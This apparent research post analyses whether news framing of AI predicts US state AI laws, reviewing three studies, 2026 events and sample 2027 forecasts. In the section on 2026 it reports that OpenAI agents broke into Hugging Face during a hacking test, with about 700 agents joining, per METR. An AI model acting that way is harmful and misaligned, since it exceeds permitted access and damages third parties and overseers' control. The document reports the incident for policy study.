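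In the main model, each extra percentage point of unemployment cut a state's odds of adopting its first AI law by about 65 percent. Higher inflation also made adoption less likely. States where Democrats controlled the whole government and states with larger economies were more likely to adopt a law, though both results are significant only at the 10 percent level. Having a neighbour with an AI law made no detectable difference.

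Parinandi and colleagues suggest that politicians avoid AI policy in hard economic times because voters think AI destroys jobs. Their argument is about framing, but they did not measure framing in the press or anywhere else. If they are right, coverage of AI replacing workers could discourage some AI laws when unemployment is high, especially laws meant to promote AI.

The inflation result is doubtful because the data cover only six years and use the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. This makes the effect of inflation hard to separate from that of everything else that changed nationally over those years, and the model estimates that each passing year multiplied the odds of adoption by about 19. Adding a measure of the machine-superiority frame from national newspapers would create the same problem, since it too would have only one value a year. A measure from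 each state's own newspapers would avoid it.

The other two studies also omit the press. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of six conditions: income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state votes. Bills tended not to pass in states with few entrepreneurs, states with a less skilled workforce, rich Democratic-leaning states, and states where a Democratic governor faced a Republican-leaning electorate. The bills counted as "not passed" include those still pending, some of which may have become law since. Brookings's explanations, such as resistance from powerful technology companies in rich states, are mostly speculation.

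Kim's (2025) dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, examined more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that a bill was much more likely to pass when its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. More co-sponsors and a larger share of technology jobs in the state also helped. Kim studied framing in the text of the bills. Democrats' bills, for example, concentrated on oversight and risk, and Republicans' on subjects such as the school curriculum and safety. The reported predictors of passage do not include news coverage.

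None of the three studies can therefore show whether framing adds anything. Their findings also differ. Parinandi and colleagues found more adoption in states with larger economies, while Kim found that bills in those states were less likely to pass. Both can be true, because a large state may introduce so many bills that it passes a few and rejects the rest.

Party is an equally unreliable predictor of AI laws. Based on Winters and Weiland's figures, 30 percent of AI bills became law in states that Trump won in 2024, compared with 13 percent elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, close to the 69 percent under full Democratic control. Parinandi told Grossmann (2025) in *Making AI policy* that his own data were "already dated" and that legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" despite the talk of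 extinction and mass unemployment.

Laws in other states have probably become a better predictor since the end of his data. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. States passed 14 more in the first half of 2026, eight of them in states under full Republican control. Most of the 14 built on the California and New York laws. The Illinois audit law also started from the California and New York rules.

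Many of these laws also assume that people have something machines lack, which is the human-superiority frame. The chatbot laws require companies to warn users that they are not talking to a person. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill, passed by California's legislature, that would stop employers from firing or disciplining people based solely on an automated decision. If an employer relied mainly on the software, a person would have to corroborate the result. Such a rule assumes that people have some judgement that the software lacks. A forecaster who watched only for machine-superiority coverage could miss laws like this.

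### Did framing or events come first in 2026?

The second half of 2026 looks like a period when a policy window might open. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

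| 2026 | Event | Political response |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 July | | States have enacted 109 AI laws |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Illinois's governor signs SB 315, which legislators had already passed |
| August | METR publishes its findings | |
| September | Coxon resigns and attention surges | Members of Congress introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| October | A poll finds that most adults think AI is developing too fast | |
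| November | | California sues OpenAI over the break-in |
| Early December | | Senator Bernie Sanders again calls for a ban |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest of these measures to turning the machine-superiority frame into law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law.

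No published study has measured how often the press used the machine-superiority frame during these months, so it is unknown whether a framing shift led to the bill. The break-in, the resignation and the bill all fall in the third quarter, so they count as simultaneous under the dating rule. Even a sharp rise in the frame's use in September would be hard to interpret, because articles about a bill to ban superintelligence are bound to discuss machines that surpass people.

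Events are the more likely explanation. The break-in gave reporters and politicians the same alarming facts, and California's lawsuit, reported by the *Los Angeles Times* in November, is about the break-in. A researcher could check this by leaving out every article that mentions Hugging Face, Coxon or the bill. If the frame still became more common before July, that would be some evidence that framing came first. If the rise disappeared, counting incidents would have been just as good an indicator.

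Public opinion doesn't settle the question either. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Both polls came after the break-in, so they can't show what people thought before it.

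So far, Congress has not followed. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the warnings seemed unlikely to move either Congress or Trump before the November elections. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs. Higher bills are far less dramatic than extinction, but voters see them every month. By July, states had already passed 28 laws on data centres, some of them to protect customers from rising prices.

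The state laws of 2026 provide little evidence about the effect of the autumn's coverage, because most legislatures had finished their sessions by July, before attention surged. California's legislature was still in session, but it was voting on bills that members had introduced months earlier. If the autumn's coverage changed legislators' minds, most of them will have their first chance to act in January 2027, so a search for new laws within three months of September would find almost none.

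### What would count as a correct forecast for 2027?

*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that CCIA, a trade association of communications and technology companies, expects state legislative activity on AI to continue in 2027. That is almost certainly right. Nearly every state in session introduced AI bills in 2026. In 2027, the four legislatures that did not meet in 2026 will be back, and most states will begin a new two-year session, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills that failed. Those calendar changes alone could cause a jump in the number of bills, so 2025, the last year with the same calendar, is a better baseline for 2027 than 2026 is.

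A forecast deserves credit only if it could easily have been wrong. The forecaster should publish it before the legislative sessions open in January and name the organisation whose count will decide whether it was right. The questions below are examples, with answers a forecaster might give without looking at news coverage.

| Question for 2027 | Record so far | Forecast without framing |
|---|---|---|
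| Will another state enact a law on frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reports? | None in 2024, two in 2025, one in 2026 | Probably |
| Will states enact more than 159 AI laws, by New York University's count? | 159 in 2025, 109 by July 2026 | Somewhat more likely than not |
| Will Congress ban superintelligence or AI that improves itself? | One bill, no law | Very unlikely |
| Will a state or the federal government repeal, narrow or postpone an important AI rule? | At least one case in both 2025 and 2026 | Probably |

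The rules that take effect on 1 January, such as those in New York's RAISE Act, should not count as new policy. Neither should a reintroduced superintelligence ban, because unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Casar has already said that a narrower ban on self-improving AI is a priority for the next Congress, so a bill on that subject would only confirm what he announced.

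Suppose a forecaster cites the autumn's coverage in giving an 80 percent chance that another state will pass a frontier law. If one does, the forecaster will have been right, but so will everyone who predicted it from the record alone. Raising the estimated chance of a federal ban from 1 to 10 percent would be a bolder claim, but a single year could hardly show which figure was better.

Forecasting which states will act would be more informative. All 50 have sessions in 2027, and their newspapers differ in how they cover AI. In January, a forecaster could rank the states first by the party in control after November's elections, the number of earlier AI bills and the laws already in force, and then by those factors plus the change in local framing since the summer. Framing would be worth adding only if the second ranking better predicted which states passed new AI laws.
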